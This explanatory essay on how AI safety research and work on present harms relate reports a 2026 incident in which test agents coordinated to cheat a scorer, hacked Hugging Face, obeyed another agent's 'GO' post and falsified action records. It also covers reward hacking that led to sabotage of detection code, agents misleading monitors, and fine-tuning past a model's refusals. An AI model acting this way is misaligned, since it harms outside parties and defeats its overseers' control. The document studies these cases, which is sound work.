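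The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining passwords and other credentials. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a related test. Agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected.

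OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI found that most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scorer would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way.

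Training had made such behaviour more likely. In one of the training runs behind the main model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed for hidden files and the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced the probing. OpenAI had also given the agents 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

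The agents' tendency to follow instructions from strangers also contributed. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. This is much the same fault as obeying a command found on a web page. Some other agents read the board, described what was happening as hacking, and declined to take part.

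The investigation was narrow. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three unpaid investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, and almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or check the company's own report, so their investigation does not confirm what OpenAI has published about its safeguards.

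Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government agency in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

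Whether the July incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. In the February safety report, the term means that AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but OpenAI eventually stopped its agents. For a separate United Nations scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, it is enough that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio says researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together that summer in a real system.

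None of this shows how likely extinction is. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, still considers the risk of an existential catastrophe "close to zero". Even if he is right, the break-in can still count as a present harm, because agents attacked his company without anyone telling them to.

### Had OpenAI left out safeguards that work?

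OpenAI's own report partly supports the view that known methods would have prevented the attack. The company had not applied the safeguards that protect its customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It was already using software to monitor agents' written reasoning elsewhere, but not in these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks more than a hundredfold.

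A hundredfold reduction is excellent mitigation, but it does not guarantee safety. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would have remained. Those seven might have achieved nothing, since the attack relied on so many agents sharing their work, but a single agent designed the method that hundreds followed. The monitor's results should also be treated with some caution, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, and the next one may look different.

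People had missed warnings as well. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how serious what the team had seen was. They rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, and within days the agents had a new message board.

### Can people use unreliable models safely?

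The strongest reply to all this is that people can use a model safely even if it is unreliable. Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but stayed under human control, and argue that keeping control of AI requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They expect its largest effects to take decades because organisations are slow to adopt new technology for important work. For catastrophic risks, they recommend making society resilient, so that it can withstand failures and recover from them.

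On this view, safety depends on how people use a system. A company can limit what a model has permission to do, a court can make the company pay for damage, and defences outside the model can stop an error from becoming a disaster. Factories have long used guards and emergency stops on dangerous machines in the same way. Kapoor helped write the 2026 safety report and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it, so they know the models' faults and are still optimistic.

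For **false statements**, the reply works well if somebody can easily check the answer. The American military could have required a second source for the imaginary cargo before sending up planes. That incident also suggests that institutions don't always wait decades before using AI for consequential work. People are imperfect checkers, though. Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence of automation bias, a tendency to trust an AI's output without enough scrutiny. A reviewer who has seen 999 correct answers may not look closely at the next one. Checking can also take as long as doing the work, so the model saves no time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom late at night probably has nobody to check the answer.

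Limiting an assistant's permissions may be the best defence available against **hidden instructions**. An assistant that reads strangers' emails can leak private information if it can also open its owner's files and send messages. Blocking its access to the files leaves it little to leak, and if it can't send anything, it can't pass the information on, though it may still give its owner a misleading summary. Companies can set these limits today with ordinary access controls, which work however cleverly the attacker writes. The limits make the assistant less convenient, since many people want one precisely so that it can read an email, find the right document and reply. But each permission they grant for this increases the damage a successful attack can do.

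The case for reducing harms without a scientific breakthrough is weakest for flattery. The conversation itself does the harm, so a company can't remove a dangerous permission and leave the useful part. It can set age limits, encourage breaks or refer people to a human adviser. Courts can hold it responsible for foreseeable injuries, though a family would have to show that the chatbot contributed to the injury. These measures could protect many people, but someone who feels understood by a chatbot may ignore a suggestion to take a break.

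For **agents that exceed their authority**, OpenAI's experience can support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the company tested dangerous models without its usual monitoring. The California Attorney General makes a similar argument in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in the account OpenAI published in August, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and it then notified Hugging Face.

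The suit, filed on 16 November, is an early test of whether liability can make AI companies more careful. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The state wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. Eighty violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit would total $400,000, which would hardly deter a large AI company. But a court could count many more violations, and an order to stop unsafe testing might cost OpenAI far more than the penalties. OpenAI told NPR that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

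A later episode suggests that better defences help but still need work. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK reports it, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. An automatic stop would have ended it sooner, and OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Building that mostly takes engineering and a willingness to lose some expensive training runs to false alarms.

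Capable agents are a harder problem than factory machines or a chatbot that invents a cargo, because they can attack the defences around them. In July, agents looked for flaws in the systems that confined them and found some that OpenAI had not known about. They also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, although the faked output that investigators saw was easy to notice. The UN panel doubts that safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them. Limited permissions and outside monitoring can reduce the harm from current agents, but if the panel is right, developers will have to keep improving both as agents improve, and may eventually need a way to train agents that don't try to escape.

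## Does long-term safety research help with present harms?

Safety researchers were studying how to keep AI systems under control long before any agent escaped. If their work also makes hiring software fairer or chatbots more truthful, neglecting it would hurt people today as well as later. Baum and Krakovna expected such benefits. Some critics of Lazar, Howard and Narayanan go further, arguing that neither near-term nor long-term work can be done well alone. Tracing where remedies for present harms came from is one way to test whether near-term work needs long-term work.

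Interpretability is the study of what a model represents and computes internally. Many researchers took it up because a very capable system might one day hide its aims, making its behaviour a poor guide to them. Its tools can also show whether a present system takes an applicant's race into account.

### Hiring bias that simple tests miss

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They used 111 real CVs from IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns, so that the same CV seemed to come from a Black or White man or woman. Any gap in interview rates was therefore due to the names and pronouns. Because the groups had identical qualifications, the test also avoided the conflict between fairness measures that arose in Amsterdam.

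Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, using one of four wordings, one of which also ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. These instructions worked in a simple test, where four open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose to 11 points, and three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

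Asking the commercial models to explain themselves before answering removed the gap between groups, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The largest gaps reached 12 percentage points, so if 1,000 applicants from each group sent in the same CVs, one group would get 120 more interviews than the other.

Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but the gap was about as large after they deleted it, and the cause remains unclear.

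The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on identical CVs. It described her 20 years of military IT experience as transferable, but gave his military background as one reason for rejecting him. Some safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, but an auditor relying on that method here would have missed the bias.

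### Moving race and gender to the midpoint

As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at each of its layers. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these numbers that varied with race or gender and then neutralised it. For race, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model invented decisions about people, some with White-associated names and some with Black-associated ones, and calculate the average activations for each group.
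2. Subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which the activations vary with race. Rescale it so that a few unusually variable numbers do not dominate, and give it a length of one. Call the result *u*.
3. Find where each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a real application, move its activations to *b* along *u* and leave everything else alone.

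If *v* is the original list of activations and *v* · *u* is its position along *u*, the edited list is

*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the White-associated average lies at 6 and the Black-associated average at 2, so that *b* is 4. An application at 5.5 and another at 2.5 both move to 4, so they no longer differ along that direction. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for gender, and applied both edits at every layer and to every token. In early trials, the simpler edit of setting the position to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

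The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test of the four open-weight models, and usually to below 1. It also worked when race was only implied, such as when a CV mentioned an alumni group at Georgetown or at Howard, a historically Black university. This is encouraging because the directions came from invented cases that included neither real CVs nor these universities.

The damage to general knowledge varied between models. Researchers check for such damage after an edit using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

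| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after | Share of candidates accepted before | Share accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The acceptance rates are from the realistic test. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to correcting bias, but that seems unlikely for the smallest model. Raising the acceptance rate of White candidates to that of Black candidates would close an 11-point gap but lift the average by only 5.5 points. Closing the smaller gender gap the same way would add less than that. The model's average rose 13.5 points, so the edit probably made it more lenient in general. An employer would have to reset its standards afterwards.

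This study involved no real hiring decisions. Its tests left out detailed job descriptions, and covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on the three commercial models. An employer that uses such a model over the internet can't use the edit either, unless the developer builds it in.

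### CVs without names

Many employers remove names from CVs before screening them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether this is enough in Singapore. They generated 100 CVs without names for real local job advertisements, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. None of the advertisements required a particular language.

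The 18 language models tested tended to favour Chinese and Caucasian men, while Malay and Indian women usually ranked near the bottom. When each CV competed against the same CV without the added stereotypical clues, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Asking the models for an explanation before they chose raised this gap to 7.2 points, but the effect varied so much between models that it may be due to chance. Because the clues were deliberately stereotypical, the results show what can sway a model but don't measure how often real applicants are harmed.

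In Singapore the models mostly favoured men, a different direction of bias from the one Karvonen and Marks had found. An employer therefore can't correct for such bias by always giving the same group extra points. In this experiment, deleting the section on languages and hobbies would have removed every difference between the versions. But in real CVs such clues are scattered through schools, jobs and references, where a model might still pick them up. Tan and colleagues think effective remedies probably require changes to both the models and the systems around them, but they did not test the midpoint edit, which would need new directions for Singapore's ethnic groups.

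### From backflips to chatbots

Training from human feedback has reached far more people than the midpoint edit. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed an early version at OpenAI and DeepMind, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their practical motive was that nobody knows how to write a precise score for a task such as cleaning a table. They linked this difficulty to the concern, which they attributed to Bostrom and others, that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

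In their experiments, a person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second model learned to give each clip a score, or reward, *r*, that would predict these choices:

probability of preferring clip 1 = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

For example, if the rewards are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73 per cent of the time. The robot then practised whatever earned a high predicted reward. It learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, without anyone defining the move mathematically.

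Five years later OpenAI used the same idea on GPT-3, a language model that often failed to follow instructions, made up facts or produced abusive text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank answers the model had written. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

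Some harms fell considerably. When the model was supposed to use only the text it was given, it added invented information in 21 per cent of its answers, down from 41 per cent. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs. It did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. When asked to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than the original GPT-3 because it followed instructions better.

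Ouyang and colleagues presented this as part of a longer programme to find methods that would also work on future systems. They worked on current systems because they could see what succeeded. Their feedback training used less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. This mattered to them because companies might not adopt a safety method that was expensive or made models worse at other tasks.

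Developers have since added other methods. Direct preference optimization, from 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own better answers. To reduce flattery, for instance, a developer can record a model's answer to a neutral question and train it to give the same answer when the user pushes for a different one. AI agents can also run the whole process. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that made a model less flattering, less politically biased and less vulnerable to some attempts to trick it into breaking its rules.

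### When AI does the safety research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested automated safety research on a larger scale. They were interested in later systems, since AI companies may eventually let AI agents work on aligning models that outperform people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an earlier project, also addressed what to do once models are smarter than us. But half of the ten faults Chen and colleagues chose are familiar present harms: social bias, leaks of private information, unsupported claims, flattery and obedience to hidden instructions.

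Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers or train on the test questions. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

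share of gap closed = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

A model that went from behaving well in 60 per cent of cases to 90 per cent would close 75 per cent of the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had to improve results on several tests at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises neglecting any one test. For example, closing three gaps by 80, 80 and 10 per cent gives a combined score of 40 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 57 per cent.

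According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, they also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents' advantage over people is smaller than it looks. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods achieved 85 per cent on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. But the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the agents could choose the best of more than 150 attempts. The agents' best method beat the best human one by only 20 per cent. The 28 researchers who took part also could not see their results and revise their ideas, whereas the agents did so constantly.

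The methods may also have damaged the models. All ten lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The study's check did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated that the methods preserved general capability, but the researchers later changed this to "largely preserving".

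Monitoring software found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight, the agent tried to mislead the software that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reports as a success.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than Sonnet. The training closed 65 per cent of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Both figures come from Petri, an automated audit in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Sonnet was trying to raise the early version's Petri score throughout, so the real difference between the two versions may be larger.

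The study is therefore good evidence that agents can reduce faults that people already know how to measure, but weaker evidence about harm to people. The social bias test, for example, measured bias in the reference letters and biographies a model wrote, and a model that improved on it might still choose unfairly between job applicants.

### Would others have found these methods anyway?

Other researchers had tried to teach machines from human judgements before 2017. Christiano and colleagues list many of them and say that their method follows the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was making it work on much more complex tasks. Companies also had an obvious reason to want a language model that follows instructions. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano stood by his reasons for working on the method. But a commenter on the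 post doubted that the method depended on him, arguing that the team that built ChatGPT would have developed it or something equally good.

If a commercial team would have developed the same method later, long-term research deserves credit for the time it saved. A two-year head start, for example, would mean two years of fewer invented facts and less abuse. That benefit could still be large because so many people use chatbots.

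The midpoint edit also has mixed origins. Karvonen and Marks trace it partly to fairness researchers who, by 2020, were removing protected attributes such as gender from language models' internal representations. Other researchers later developed the midpoint version while studying why chatbots refuse some requests, and Karvonen and Marks brought it back to fairness. Around the same time, Nguyen and Tan erased information about race from two smaller models and cut bias by about half, though their method did not generalize well to differently worded prompts. Someone with no interest in later risks might therefore have eventually found a reliable edit.

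A more serious complaint is that training from human feedback made AI more dangerous by making it easier to sell. Another participant in the discussion guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI's capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano thought human feedback had a much smaller commercial effect, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

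This dispute affects how much credit human feedback deserves for reducing harm, as well as how much blame it deserves for starting a race. Both effects were small if imitation would have worked nearly as well, and large if ChatGPT could not have succeeded without human feedback. Greater popularity can also cancel out the improvement. With 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs per conversation, the total still rises if people have more than a third more conversations.

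Human feedback also encouraged flattery, so some of the later research is repairing damage that an earlier safety method helped to cause.

None of this looks much like a scientific breakthrough. Christiano and colleagues scaled up a known approach, and the midpoint edit uses averages and subtraction. The automated researchers proposed many methods against flattery, but 98 per cent were versions of one published technique. This supports Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's view that progress on present harms doesn't have to wait for an unpredictable advance. But even though the research was steady, its benefits were hard to foresee. In 2017, a funder who cared only about abusive or untruthful software would have had little reason to fund research on teaching a robot to do a backflip.

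### Useful or indispensable?

Many remedies for present harms don't draw on research into long-term risks. Obermeyer and colleagues changed a hospital algorithm's target, Detroit required independent evidence before an arrest, and the Take It Down Act gave platforms a deadline for removing intimate images. The claim that near-term work can't be done well without long-term research is therefore too strong as a general rule.

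Long-term safety research more plausibly helps with general-purpose models, where training from human feedback became a standard way to reduce several harms at once. Karvonen and Marks's hiring study comes closest to showing that such research was needed, because the interpretability-based edit succeeded where instructions had failed. But telling a model to be fair is a weak baseline. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that further training aimed at the bias might also reduce it, and they did not compare the two methods. If ordinary training worked as well on the same CVs, an employer could reduce the bias without interpretability.

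## Does work on present harms prepare for later risks?

Safety research has also borrowed techniques from work on present harms, as the history of the midpoint edit shows. But one borrowed technique doesn't show that repairing a city's welfare software makes superintelligence any safer. People who expect such benefits argue that present and future harms have the same causes, that the same institutions can deal with both, or that present harms themselves make a catastrophe more likely. Each of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong.

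### Do the harms have the same causes?

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) responded to the complaint that the *Statement on AI Risk* distracts from present harms. Both had volunteered to help write the Statement and collect signatures. They think present harms and the risk of extinction share two root causes: nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do exactly what people intend, and competition combined with weak accountability rewards companies for releasing systems without enough checks.

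Their example of the design problem is the American health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. This is an awkward choice, because the software did what its developers had asked, and changing what it predicted removed most of the measured bias.

Brauner and Chan could reply that some bias remained, and that asking for the wrong thing is part of the alignment problem. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) treats specifying goals as one element of that problem. But two things made the hospital software easier to fix than a more capable system might be. The researchers could check its scores against diagnoses and blood tests, and the software did nothing to stop anyone changing its target. If an AI is better than its overseers at a task, they may have no independent way to check its work. If it has a goal of its own, it may resist correction.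 Repairing hospital software teaches people to question the targets they set, but gives them little practice with either of these problems.

The health algorithm is better evidence for the other cause, since many similar algorithms stayed in use for years after researchers published a correction. Brauner and Chan also blame commercial pressure for Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users after a rushed release. Competition and weak accountability therefore seem to be causes of both present and future harms.

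Work on a present harm helps with later risks only if it acts on a cause they share. Retraining one hospital's model doesn't change other sellers' incentives, but requiring sellers to test their products before hospitals can buy them would. Brauner and Chan propose similarly broad measures, such as independent audits of AI laboratories and government monitoring of large amounts of computing power. But monitoring computing power would do little about a small predictive model like Rotterdam's, which needs very little of it.

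### When a small fault spreads

General-purpose models provide better evidence of a shared technical cause. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it eight selected open questions about other subjects, and about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, such as recommending that AI enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The retrained model's rate was much lower on a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

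Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone was not enough, and the apparent intent to deceive the user seems to have mattered. Another model learned to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its wider misbehaviour also depended on the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have missed it.

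Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to teach a model a narrow task without side effects on its other behavior. They found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Narrow training shifted the models' activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated questions, which may help explain why the bad behavior spreads. Activations from before the training also helped predict which questions the model would answer badly afterward, so developers might be able to find some weak spots in advance.

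Betley's team created the fault on purpose, but reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, often arises by itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage that code in 12 per cent of attempts.

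Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model went on cheating. This is probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the sort of system that breaks rules.

If these results hold for stronger models, a company that stops its coding assistant from faking test results is also doing long-term safety work. The July 2026 agents were trying to cheat on a test too, although nobody has shown that this mechanism was responsible. But the experiments concern training general-purpose models, so they are not evidence that a fairer credit score would make future AI safer.

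### Can the same laws cover both?

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the legal scholars Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that once legislators have regulated present harms, they can amend those laws to deal with new threats instead of starting from nothing. The article suggests screening models before release, setting rules for how AI companies govern themselves, and making companies liable for damage. It also recommends red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A red team that checks whether a chatbot produces abuse can also learn how easy the chatbot is to manipulate and how much dangerous information it contains.

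The longer law review article opens with an experiment that shows a limit of screening. Researchers at MIT asked a Meta model how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. After they spent about $200 on further training, it gave advice. A regulator who screened only the original model might well have approved it. Tokson and colleagues therefore want oversight at every major stage, including changes after release.

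American states have passed laws on both kinds of risk. Legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*. But an individual law often covers only one kind:

| Law | Duties aimed at present harms | Duties aimed at loss of control or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
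| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audits of hiring tools | None |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Notice, explanation and human review of decisions | None |
| Take It Down Act | Removal of intimate images within 48 hours | None |
| California's SB 53 | None specific to them | Reports on critical incidents and on risks from models used internally |
| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses, and rules for hiring, credit and benefits | Testing and incident reports for the most capable models |

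The EU AI Act covers present harms and later risks mostly through separate duties, but it reuses one definition for both, which makes that definition a good test of whether work on present harms prepares for later risks. Providers of the most capable models must report any "serious incident". According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as hiring software, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. An incident counts if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

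That wording could cover a discriminatory hiring tool, but it is hard to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, the company does not count as critical infrastructure, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

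This partly supports Tokson and colleagues. Europe already had a reporting duty and an office to receive reports, so the Commission could extend the rules without waiting for a new statute. But the old definition was a poor fit, and companies may exploit the uncertainty.

California's SB 53 has a similar problem, even though legislators wrote it for advanced AI from the start. A company has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk only if the harm involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI argues that companies should have to report escapes and autonomous cyberattacks whether or not they do harm, as well as near misses. Regulators can learn about biased hiring by counting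 the people it has already affected, but if they waited to count the harm from an irreversible loss of control, it would be too late to regulate.

Experience enforcing rules on present harms applies to later risks better than the definitions in those rules do. Under its hiring law, New York City learned little about hiring software, partly because employers who commissioned no audit produced no evidence against themselves. Anyone who had studied that law could have predicted the same weakness in SB 53, under which a developer that assesses the risks of its internal models less thoroughly can report less to the state.

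Courts can also apply the same general principles to both kinds of harm. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns discrimination and California's suit against OpenAI concerns escaped agents, though neither court has decided whether the company is liable. But liability is a weaker deterrent for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion risks causing $50 trillion of damage, the most it can lose is 1 per cent of that.

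Licensing, one of the proposals listed in a summary on Arbel's website, would avoid this problem by stopping a dangerous system before release. None of the laws in the table requires a licence. Licensing needs a test that applicants can pass or fail. A city can set a minimum impact ratio for hiring software, but nobody knows what test result would show that a much more capable model is safe. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn more generally in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that lawyers may propose rules that are technically impossible.

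### Could present harms make a catastrophe more likely?

Reducing present harms might lower existential risk even if no law or method carried over. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe ways in which existing AI could contribute to a catastrophe. A risk factor, in their sense, need not be able to destroy humanity by itself. It makes some other disaster more likely or leaves people less able to respond. They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for its parts varies:

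- **Misinformation could weaken the response to a pandemic.** False claims about COVID-19 and vaccines did spread widely on social media, where AI systems choose what people see. It is less clear how much of this the systems caused, since many people were looking for such claims anyway.
- **Rivalry over AI could lead to war or careless development.** Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to American officials who already described China's progress as a threat. The imaginary weapons cargo of 2026 is more direct evidence that AI could start a conflict, but officials noticed the error in time.
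- **Surveillance could help a repressive government last indefinitely.** They cite Steven Feldstein, who found AI surveillance in every major region and in democracies as well as autocracies. That shows how far the technology has spread, but not that it can make a regime permanent.

Even if work on present harms does reduce later risks, the reduction could be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war this century is 5 per cent and that AI-made falsehoods raise it to 5.5 per cent. Preventing a fifth of that increase would lower the chance to 5.4 per cent. That reduction would matter a great deal because the harm is nuclear war, but a direct agreement on nuclear weapons might achieve more.

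Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms gradually weaken the economy, politics and public trust until society collapses permanently after a shock it could once have survived. Most accounts of existential risk instead describe a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In her imagined 2040, AI has already put many people out of work and made it hard to tell real news from fake. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and distrust prevents governments from organising a response.

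She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which began as a local outbreak and disrupted economies everywhere. But the world economy recovered from the pandemic, so the example is better evidence that shocks spread than that collapse would be permanent. Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she calls for simulations to test the hypothesis.

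Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as public resistance. Suppose, for example, that public trust stands at 60 out of 100, that AI harms reduce it by 3 points a year, and that a society can no longer deal with a crisis once trust falls below 30. If courts, journalists and campaigners restore 2 points a year, trust reaches 30 after 30 years, but if they restore 3, it stays at 60. In such a case, a modest improvement in how a society deals with present harms could prevent collapse.

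Jedlička slightly overstates his case, since Kasirzadeh's diagram of the decline includes temporary recoveries. But she does not estimate how strong these recoveries would be, and people do resist. For example, twenty-five organisations are challenging the French benefits algorithm. Jedlička also expects resistance to create dangers, because fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

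### Losing influence to AI that works

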